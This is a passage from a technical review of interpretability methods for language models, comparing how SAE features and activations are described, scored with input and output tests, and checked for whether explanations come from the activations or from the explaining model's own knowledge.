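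Training can improve accuracy even without selecting the best of several scales. For Wikipedia topics, the researchers used a text-similarity search to check whether a description retrieved the right topic from about 50,000. At a single scale, an adapter with a full matrix succeeded for 82.9% of held-out topics, compared with 0.04% without training. With the best of six scales, the rates were 93.7% and 1.3%.

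Selection has a much larger effect in an experiment on unstated reasoning. For example, the model correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and the researchers checked whether descriptions of its activations mentioned Plato, whom the prompt doesn't name. They found the unstated name for 455 of 500 such prompts with a trained adapter and 282 without one. They sampled ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and about 20 token positions, or about 6,400 per prompt, and counted a prompt as a success if any description contained the name. Among the prompts on which both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of descriptions contained the name with the adapter and 0.38% without it. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to pick it out from all the other descriptions.

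### Matching the vector to the local activations

Two later methods calculate the vector's length from the activations around it and train the explaining model itself. In August 2026, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, used the rule

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the feature direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the residual stream at the insertion tokens, and α is a relative strength, normally 0.2. The researchers add the vector at the last four tokens of the prompt, at the layer on which the SAE was trained. They use the same relative strength for every feature, so they don't have to search for a scale. The comments on *Self-explaining SAE features* similarly suggest making the vector about as long as ordinary activations, but here the researchers add the vector instead of replacing the activation, and make it shorter.

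Meng and colleagues then fine-tuned the layers after the insertion point on up to 48,000 pairs of features and Neuronpedia explanations. They trained versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. A judge model decided whether each new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version inserted the vector at layer 16 of the largest model. Its explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of 1,000 features that met the quality standard for the training data, and for 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter standard.

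The table shows how those two results changed with α. The second column gives the angle by which the vector would turn the stream if they were perpendicular.

| Relative strength | Turn | Standard features | Stricter features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.6 | 31.0° | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| 1.0 | 45.0° | 52.7% | 53.4% |

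Agreement hardly changed between strengths of 0.1 and 1.0 when the researchers retrained the model for each strength. This shows that a model can learn to interpret vectors across a wide range of lengths. The extreme sensitivity of untrained self-explanation may therefore have less to do with the vector's length than with the model's lack of practice at reading such vectors. The table doesn't show what would happen if a user changed the strength after training.

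Without fine-tuning, agreement was 1.6% and 1.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 pairs raised it to 36.4% and 41.3%. The figures without fine-tuning aren't a fair measure of self-explanation with a searched scale, because they come from a single strength and a prompt in which the model completes "The target concept is:" after an "internal intervention".

The agreement rates also need some caution because the judge accepts an explanation that is broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it. More importantly, many Neuronpedia explanations are poor. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating texts had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate explanation, which is 11.5% of the full sample.

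The researchers therefore used another language model to filter the pairs for coherence, specificity and consistency with the activating texts. This makes agreement with the reference more meaningful, but it restricts the test to features that already have a good explanation. The results don't show how well the method works on the other features, which most need a new explanation.

Some examples suggest that training can fix the earlier problem of explanations that capture a word's meaning but don't identify the word itself. One feature activates most strongly on "forever" in every text. Neuronpedia's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model outputs "forever". Another feature activates on words such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", and the model outputs "gu- prefix". Untrained self-explanation had failed on a similar feature for "Char". These are selected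 cases, and the paper has no systematic test of whether the trained model's answers are more accurate than the references when the two differ.

### Training on the feature's own activations

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) inserts the vector in a similar way but uses a different kind of training. It adds the feature direction at one placeholder after the model's second layer, scaled to the length of the activation already there, so the relative strength is 1 for every feature.

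They begin by fine-tuning the model on Neuronpedia's default explanations, then use the SAE to correct it:

1. The model writes six candidate explanations of a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
3. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is usually the highest-scoring one among those at least 15% below the best.
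4. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of answers, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

They do this twice, using the improved model to write the candidates for the second round. To evaluate the final model, they generate ten new sentences from each explanation and count those that activate the feature above half its recorded maximum. This is stricter than Pepper and colleagues' test, in which any activation counts. The table shows the share of sentences that passed, averaged over 300 unseen features per layer.

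| Model and layer | Default label | Claude Sonnet 4.5 label | GPT-5 label | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
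| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the default labels. On Gemma 2 9B, replacing them with labels from a stronger model nearly doubled the score. The choice of labelling model can therefore matter more than the choice between auto-interp and a trained explainer. This is another reason not to generalise from the 2024 comparison, which used GPT-3.5 labels.

SAEExplainer scored highest in every row, but its lead over the best alternative label ranged from under 3 points to over 9. In a separate significance test on layer 15 of Llama, it led the GPT-5 labels by 5.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7. The GPT-5 labels scored 52.5% in that test, not 54.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

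The training reward also uses the same kind of test as the evaluation. He and colleagues used different prompts to write the texts, which prevents the model from learning the quirks of one prompt. But training still favours explanations that produce strong activations, and these aren't always the most complete. When the researchers increased the candidates from two to ten, more test sentences activated the feature, but the explanations became worse at identifying text steered with it. The researchers suggest that selecting for the strongest activation narrows an explanation's meaning.

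One Llama feature is an example of this narrowing. After fine-tuning alone, the model described it as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the test sentences activated the feature strongly enough. After both rounds of preference training, the description mentioned the building, commissioning, cancellation and fate of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and all of the test sentences did. The new description is clearly better at triggering the feature, but the score doesn't measure whether the feature also fires on something the description leaves out.

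In a human evaluation that used no generated texts, three people read an explanation and chose which of two texts activated the feature. One text was a real high-activation example, and the other didn't activate the feature at all. They chose correctly for an average of 43.7 of the 50 features with SAEExplainer, 40.7 with the Claude labels and 37.3 with the GPT labels. With so few judgments, SAEExplainer's small lead over the Claude labels could be due to chance. The default labels, which SAEExplainer's first stage of training relies on, scored 31.0, only six more than guessing would give.

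## Testing a description against a feature's inputs and effects

The human evaluation by He et al. tested descriptions only against features' inputs. Every output test depends on a steering strength, and a bad choice can make a true description fail or a poor one pass. Input tests avoid this problem because they involve no steering.

### Predicting when a feature fires

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to test descriptions of neurons, the individual units of a network. A language model reads the description and a text, then predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, a prediction of 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 0.97, and a prediction of 10, 0, 0 and 0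 scores −0.44.

Paulo and colleagues object that researchers usually run this test only on texts that activate the feature. Most SAE features are inactive on more than 99.9% of text, so a description should above all distinguish the texts that activate a feature from those that don't. Simulation is also expensive. They estimate that simulating 100,000 features on 100 texts each would cost $18,700 with Llama 70B if the model predicts one token at a time. A faster version would cost $3,600 but requires access to the probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

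Detection scoring, the excerpt-prediction test described earlier, needs only a yes or no for each text and costs $588 for the same job. Paulo and colleagues used it to compare ways of writing descriptions, testing each feature on 100 excerpts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The median accuracy for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

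In their third test, fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. A description can do well on one test and badly on another. One feature had the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because the scoring model could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs appear in almost any text. A description of web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, which requires the model to predict which part of the link activates the feature.

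Detection is easier when the non-activating excerpts come from random text. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in the financial sense. Random excerpts rarely contain "bank", so the description "the word bank" would score well even though it is too broad. Paulo and colleagues suggest using excerpts that activate features with similar directions instead. They note that many existing descriptions can't distinguish between such features.

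### Writing texts that should activate it

Pepper and colleagues and He and colleagues used generation scoring, which measures the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison with neutral text. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The description passes if the feature's highest activation in each sentence is, on average, greater for the first five.

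This test is easy to pass. If one of the five activating sentences scores 3 and all the other sentences, activating and neutral, score 0, the means are 0.6 and 0, so the description passes with one success in five. A single outlier can also make a good description fail. If all five activating sentences score 1.5, but one neutral sentence scores 9 and the rest score 0, the neutral mean is 1.8, which is higher than the activating mean of 1.5.

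Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use a measure that depends less on single values. They compare the written texts with random texts from a natural dataset, because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. For every pair of one written and one natural text, they check which activates the feature more. If A is the share of pairs in which the written text wins, then

Clarity = |2A − 1|

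An A of 0.9 gives a Clarity of 0.8, and an A of 0.5 gives 0. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept by activating less. Ties can distort the score for SAE features, whose activations are mostly zero. Suppose half of the written texts activate a feature and all other texts, written and natural, leave it at zero. The formula counts a tie as a loss for the written text, so A is 0.5 and Clarity is 0. Counting a tie as half a win would make A 0.75 and Clarity 0.5.

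Two further scores, Responsiveness and Purity, use natural texts from across the feature's activation range. A language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each text, and Puri and colleagues discard the texts where it is partly present. Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to the remaining texts. Purity is the average precision of ranking those texts from highest to lowest activation. For each text with the concept, a researcher calculates the share with the concept among all texts ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. If the texts with the concept rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and Purity is 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, Purity is 0.42.

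The combination of scores can indicate what is wrong with a description. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was about belts. Texts written from this description didn't activate the feature reliably, so Clarity was low. Responsiveness and Purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature did mention a belt. Another description captured its feature's main concept but had low Purity because the feature also responded to other things. Generation scoring alone could give this description a high score.

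Choosing descriptions by one input score can also lower another. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a model whose training favoured high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher Clarity and Responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower Purity.

### How much the pipeline moves a score

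A description's score also depends on details unrelated to whether the description is true. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores changed with the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, and the description's wording. The tests used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

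For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Between-feature variance reflects stable differences between features, and within-feature variance reflects how much one feature's score changes when the detail changes. Here, values below 0.5 count as poor and values of 0.75 or more count as good. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each table cell lists the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second.

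| Detail varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

For all four scores and both models, these details together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. Averages hide this problem, since Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. But the lists of the ten features with the best simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped between two random draws about as much as chance would produce,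 or less.

Some of the variation between corpora may reflect real differences in the text, since a feature for programming syntax has little to respond to on Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, two collections of general text that also gave inconsistent scores. It can't explain variation between samples from the same corpus.

A low ICC can occur because features differ little from each other, even if their scores are not far off. If the within-feature variance is 0.001, the ICC is 0.8 when the variance between features is 0.004, but only 0.33 when it is 0.0005. The error is the same size in both cases, but it matters more in the second because the features are harder to rank. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

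Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were unstable even when only the description's wording changed, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier result. When people rated 81 descriptions against texts, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing followed the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The studies used different models and scoring models, so both results could be true if fuzzing works well in one setup and poorly in another. To compare two descriptions of a feature, a researcher should at least score both on the same excerpts, then repeat the comparison on a new sample of excerpts.

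### Measuring an effect on the output

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, tests whether a description becomes more likely once the reader has seen steered text. The procedure for one feature is:

1. Take 30 excerpts that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token on which it fires.
2. Have the model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with a multiple of the feature direction added from the last prompt token onwards.
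3. Show each text to a scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed by an unfinished statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something.
4. Record the probability that the scoring model gives to the description as the end of that statement.

The score is the average difference in log-probability:

S = average ln p(description | steered text) − average ln p(description | ordinary text)

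If the description "fruits and vegetables" has a probability of 0.02 after a steered text and 0.002 after an ordinary one, that pair of texts contributes ln 10, or about 2.30, to the score. A description scores 0 if steering makes it no more likely.

The score depends heavily on the steering strength. If the strength is too low, the two texts are nearly the same and every description scores close to 0, even a correct one. If it is too high, the model produces much the same output whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe. For example, the output "hair hair hair" would give the description "hair" a high score, even if steering with the feature could never produce a usable sentence about hair.

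Paulo and colleagues compare features at equal KL divergence between the ordinary and steered next-token predictions. They find each feature's steering strength by binary search, stopping when the divergence is within 10% of the target. Suppose the target is 0.5 and the right strength lies between 20 and 80. A strength of 50 gives a divergence of 0.8, which is too high, so the search tries 35. That gives 0.4, which is too low, so it tries 42.5. The result is 0.53, which is within 10% of the target. The method can miss the target because the divergence doesn't always rise with strength.

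Steering features to the same divergence makes comparisons between them fairer, but a researcher still has to choose the target divergence. Paulo and colleagues tried several targets and found that real SAE features scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, especially at higher divergences. A score therefore means little unless the target is reported with it. They also shuffled the descriptions between features and found that the features' own descriptions scored higher. This control is particularly useful because it changes only the description, not the steered text.

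Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a multiple-choice test instead. They steer the model separately with the described feature and two random others, using three open-ended prompts such as "I think". For each prompt, they clamp the feature to four increasing values and generate up to 25 tokens at each value, which gives 12 texts per feature. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and tries to pick the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

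KL divergence, measured on the next token after each prompt, also makes the amplification levels comparable between features. Because the judge sees all four levels together, one bad level is less likely to decide the result. If three levels do nothing and the fourth produces text about weddings, the judge can still match the description "weddings". If all four are too weak, the judge has to guess. Levels that are too strong may not prevent a match, because incoherent text made up of wedding words also identifies the right set. A pass therefore doesn't show that steering produces usable text.

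The result also depends on the two alternative sets. "Sport" would probably pass as a description of a tennis feature if the other sets were about tax law and cooking, but might fail if one were about football. Since the alternatives are random, passing mostly shows that a description is roughly right, not that it is precise.

Puri and colleagues score the output side directly with a measure they call Faithfulness. They have the model continue random natural texts while they set the feature to various multiples of its highest observed activation. For neurons, they multiply the neuron's current activation, with negative factors included. A language model then rates whether the concept appears in each continuation. If R₀ is the share with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R* the highest share at any factor, then

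Faithfulness = max(R* − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

Suppose the concept appears in 10% of continuations at a steering factor of zero, and in 30%, 55% and 40% at three increasing factors. The score is (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.5.

This score depends only on the best factor, so a badly chosen strength doesn't lower a true description's score as long as the range includes a good one. But adding more factors can only raise the score, partly by luck, as with Pepper and colleagues' best of six attempts. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations whatever the factor, and a researcher samples 20 continuations at each of eight factors, the best factor will show about 20% on average, giving a score of about 0.11 to a feature that has no effect. The formula also doesn't include coherence. Choosing the factor on separate texts, with a check for coherence, would reduce both problems.

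### Descriptions made from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also write descriptions from a feature's effects. Their first method, VocabProj, normalises the feature direction v and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix gives every token a score. An explainer model then writes the description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The method needs only this one matrix multiplication and doesn't require choosing a steering strength, but it ignores any effects the direction would have through later layers.

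The second method, TokenChange, includes the effect of the later layers. It runs the model on 32 random prompts, clamps the feature to a high value and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer model receives the 20 tokens whose logits changed most in each direction. These tokens may differ between clamp values, so the choice of strength matters here too.

Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test but worse on the output test than descriptions from outputs (VocabProj and TokenChange). For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74.0% for TokenChange. For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right steered texts for 49.2% of the descriptions from activating texts, 56.5% of those from VocabProj and 54.9% of those from TokenChange.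 All three rates are well above a third, but the judge still couldn't identify the effects of many features.

Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher can check a description such as "in business contexts, promotes words about war" against both the feature's inputs and its effects.

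### Features that respond to one thing and promote another

Early evidence that input tests don't establish a feature's effect on the model's output came from neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They checked whether each neuron activated on all the texts that referred to the described concept and on no others. They also intervened on the neuron to see whether it played a causal role in how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

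That result is now mainly of historical interest. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is partly why researchers turned to SAEs. The descriptions also did badly on the neurons' inputs, so their failure on effects isn't surprising. The study shows that a confident description can be wrong about both, but it is weaker evidence that a description can be right about the inputs and wrong about the effects.

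Arad and colleagues provide stronger evidence with SAE features. They apply the unembedding matrix to each feature direction, as in VocabProj, and keep the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the new prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

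(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity without steering. With 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a rank of 10 reduces p by only 0.004%, so for a token near the top the score is practically the increase in probability.

The "primary" feature, from layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The hair feature, from layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Across 100 random features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

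Neither score uses a written description, so they are only a limited test of whether a description is faithful. An input score of 0 for the hair feature means that the tokens it fires on aren't the tokens it promotes, but a researcher might still be able to describe the texts it fires on. The scores do show that a one-concept description, such as "hair" or "primary", will often be right about only the feature's inputs or only its effects.

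The output score also uses a single steering factor of 10. A feature that needs a higher factor would look ineffective, and one that breaks the text at 10 can still score highly because the score measures only the promoted tokens. The score still works for choosing features. For each feature, Arad and colleagues chose the steering factor with the highest ratio of promoted tokens in the text to the text's perplexity. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens per text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens as the output score. On AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, keeping features with scores of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

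Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Features that were hard to describe from their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe from their effects. But the two scores came from different descriptions of each feature, one based on activating texts and the other on the tokens that steering promoted. The correlation therefore doesn't show how often a single description passes one test and fails the other.

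### Labels that miss effects at other strengths

A description that passes an output test at one steering strength can also fail to describe the feature's effects at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the coefficient for feature 3997 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature they had labelled as an AI disclaimer combined with comparisons to humans. The table shows the results for three questions about the model's interests, with 36 responses at each coefficient. A response counts as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences contain at least two words such as "we" or "our", and more of them than words such as "I" or "my".

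| Coefficient | Disclaimer | "We" voice | Flagged by standard detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

With steering at −200, the "we" voice appeared in every response, up from 5.6% without steering, while disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. The text was as coherent as unsteered text by the available measures. One response began "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'" and later discussed "our ability to generate human-like text".

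At −200, all 36 responses had the "we" voice and 22 of them (61.1%) still had a disclaimer, so the two mostly occurred together, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. Pushing against a disclaimer feature should make disclaimers rarer, and they became steadily rarer from 0 to −400, so the disclaimer rate alone fits the label. The label isn't simply false, but it is incomplete on the output side because it leaves out the "we" voice.

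This makes the problem easy to miss. A researcher who steered only at +200 would see disclaimers in nearly every response and might think this confirmed the label, although the unsteered model produces just as many. One who steered only at −200 and counted disclaimers would find the expected drop and also accept the label. To notice the "we" voice, the researcher would have to read the responses or count something the label doesn't mention. Measuring how often random directions of the same length produce a "we" voice would also help show whether it is specific to this feature.

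The Qwen disclaimer feature's effect contradicts its label more directly, but the generated text is worse. The next table compares this feature with two other Qwen features. For the disclaimer feature, the table gives the percentage of 96 responses to questions about the model's identity that contained disclaimers. For the other two, it gives the percentage of 72 responses to the mixed set of introspective and everyday prompts that contained philosophical vocabulary, such as "consciousness" or "existence".

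| Qwen feature and measure | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclaimer: disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| AI disclaimer: flagged | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Humans creating art: philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Humans creating art: flagged | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Metaphysical questions: philosophical words | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
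| Metaphysical questions: flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |

Amplifying a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At a steering strength of +500, the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, while introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The disclaimer rate also fell on eight new prompts, from 23% to 2%. The label therefore fails to predict the effect at this strength, but most of that effect appears in the repetitive text that the standard detector missed.

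Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use the other two features for comparison. With the feature for humans creating art, philosophical vocabulary increases almost monotonically with the coefficient, apart from a small drop at the end. With the feature for metaphysical questions, it seems to rise and then fall, as it does with the disclaimer feature. But at +1,000, the standard detector flagged 88.9% of the metaphysical feature's responses as loops or other broken text, so the fall is a breakdown and not a second behaviour. A researcher who looked only at philosophical vocabulary couldn't tell whether a fall came from broken text or a second behaviour.

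The monotonic feature is a weaker comparison than it seems. The detector flagged few of its responses, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's verifiers later rejected its most changed text as degenerate, one of ten such cases. The measure counts philosophical words rather than mentions of humans or art, so a steady rise in it doesn't confirm the feature's label.

Some of the mismatch may come from the original labels rather than the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen based those labels on the model's own answers to introspective questions, whereas auto-interp normally uses a large and varied corpus. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the four answers that most activated the Qwen disclaimer feature, it described the feature in two independent runs as introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Neither description mentioned disclaimers, though half of the answers began with one.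 Introspective reflection fits the contemplative text produced at +500 better than the original label does.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also had the model label 12 responses steered at +500. In both runs, it described "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". They argue that steering revealed a property that was not visible in the activating texts. But the activating texts were all introspective, while the steered responses answered both introspective questions and questions about recipes, engines and tyres, so the words "any topic" may come partly from the choice of prompts. Labelling unsteered answers to the same prompts would help separate the effect of steering from that of the prompts.

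The positive evidence consists of two features, both concerning how small models talk about themselves. One has an unlabelled effect in coherent text, and the other has an effect that is coherent in only a minority of responses. These cases show that a label can pass a test at one strength and miss a large effect at another, but not how often this happens. The 50-feature screen on Qwen doesn't provide a rate either, because its rule would also have missed the Qwen disclaimer feature, whose usual vocabulary increased instead of falling. Until someone measures the rate on a model that stays coherent over a wider range of strengths, testing a label at one strength provides evidence about that strength only.

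## Whether an explanation comes from the vector or from the model's own knowledge

Input and output tests can show whether a description is true of a feature, but not where the explaining model got it. Suppose the model under study reads "the currency of Japan", and a researcher inserts its last activation into a prompt that asks for a currency. The explaining model correctly answers "yen". The model under study may have worked out "yen" and stored it in the activation, or the activation may contain only "Japan" and the explaining model may have supplied "yen" from its own knowledge. The difference matters when the model under study has learned something unusual, because an explanation drawn from general knowledge will be wrong but sound just as plausible.

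An isolated feature direction comes without input text, but the explaining model can still base its explanation on its prompt or its training. When Pepper and colleagues inserted a vector of zeros through one of their adapters, the model described a Russian composer.

### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's activations but not by prompting the model. They began with a task that earlier studies had used to test explanations of activations. The target model (the one under study) reads a text about a subject such as the United States. The explaining model must then use the target's activations to name something related, such as the country's currency.

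The experiment tested Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation, and LIT, which inserts the activations of the whole text into a model fine-tuned to answer questions about them. In the baseline, the same model read the text and the question, with no activations inserted. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Target and explaining model | LIT | *Patchscopes* | Text only |
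|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so a good score on this task doesn't show that an explanation contains anything beyond the text.

They also checked whether the activations hold enough of the text for LIT to answer from it. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. Its accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. LIT could therefore be answering from a recovered version of the text, although the experiment doesn't show that it does.

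### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by training the target model on biographies of invented people, with made-up names, countries and favourite foods. An explaining model without this training could get the answers only from the activations, and it got none right with either method.

In another version, the names and facts were realistic, but the researchers shuffled the facts so that a name no longer predicted the country or food paired with it. The explanations then matched what one would guess from the names better than they matched what the target had learned.

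They also varied which model had learned about the invented people. The table averages the results over six attributes.

| Trained on the invented people | *Patchscopes* | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0 | 0 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Explaining model only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the target knew nothing about these people, so the correct answers must have come from the explaining model. Accuracy was no higher when both models knew the facts, so the correct answers in that case aren't evidence that the explaining model read the activations either. Guessing may account for much of the accuracy in both rows. When both models had the training, each attribute had at most ten possible answers. *Patchscopes* also produces one output for each layer of the explaining model and gets credit if any of them contains the right answer.

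The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret because the answers may not have been easy to read from the target's activations by any method. A linear classifier trained on those activations averaged only about 0.25 when both models knew the facts. The study shows that correct answers can come entirely from the explaining model, but it leaves open whether explanations can ever convey what only the target knows.

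### A model explaining its own features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned several models to describe SAE feature directions from Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models on new feature directions, on whole activations from web text, and on differences between the activations for two versions of a sentence. Where needed, they added a linear map from the target model's activations to the explaining model's, which they either fitted in advance to align the two models or initialized randomly.

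The judge's score in the next table measures agreement with existing labels. The other columns give simulation scores. All are multiplied by 100.

| Explaining model | Features, judge | Features, simulation | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fitted map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
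| Llama 3.1 70B, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, random map | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The researchers conclude that a model is best explained by itself and its close variants. Llama 3 8B did as well as the target, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The 70B model's results are consistent with this, since fitting the map nearly tripled its score on whole activations. The researchers never fitted a map for Qwen, so its low scores may partly reflect a poor translation.

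The advantage is also much smaller for isolated features than for whole activations. With a fitted map, the 70B model matched the target's simulation score on features and was about two points behind on the judge's score.

These results don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies use "privileged" differently. The first study tests whether an explanation contains information that isn't in the input text, while Li and colleagues test whether a model explains itself better than other models do. Both results can hold for whole activations, since Llama may be better than Qwen at recovering the word "Paris" from a Llama activation even if "Paris" was in the input text.

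A text-only baseline isn't possible for isolated features because there is no text to recover. Good descriptions of new features are therefore better evidence that the explaining model used the vector. But the labels describe what activates each feature, so this evidence applies only to explanations of a feature's inputs. The model may also still fill in details from its own knowledge.

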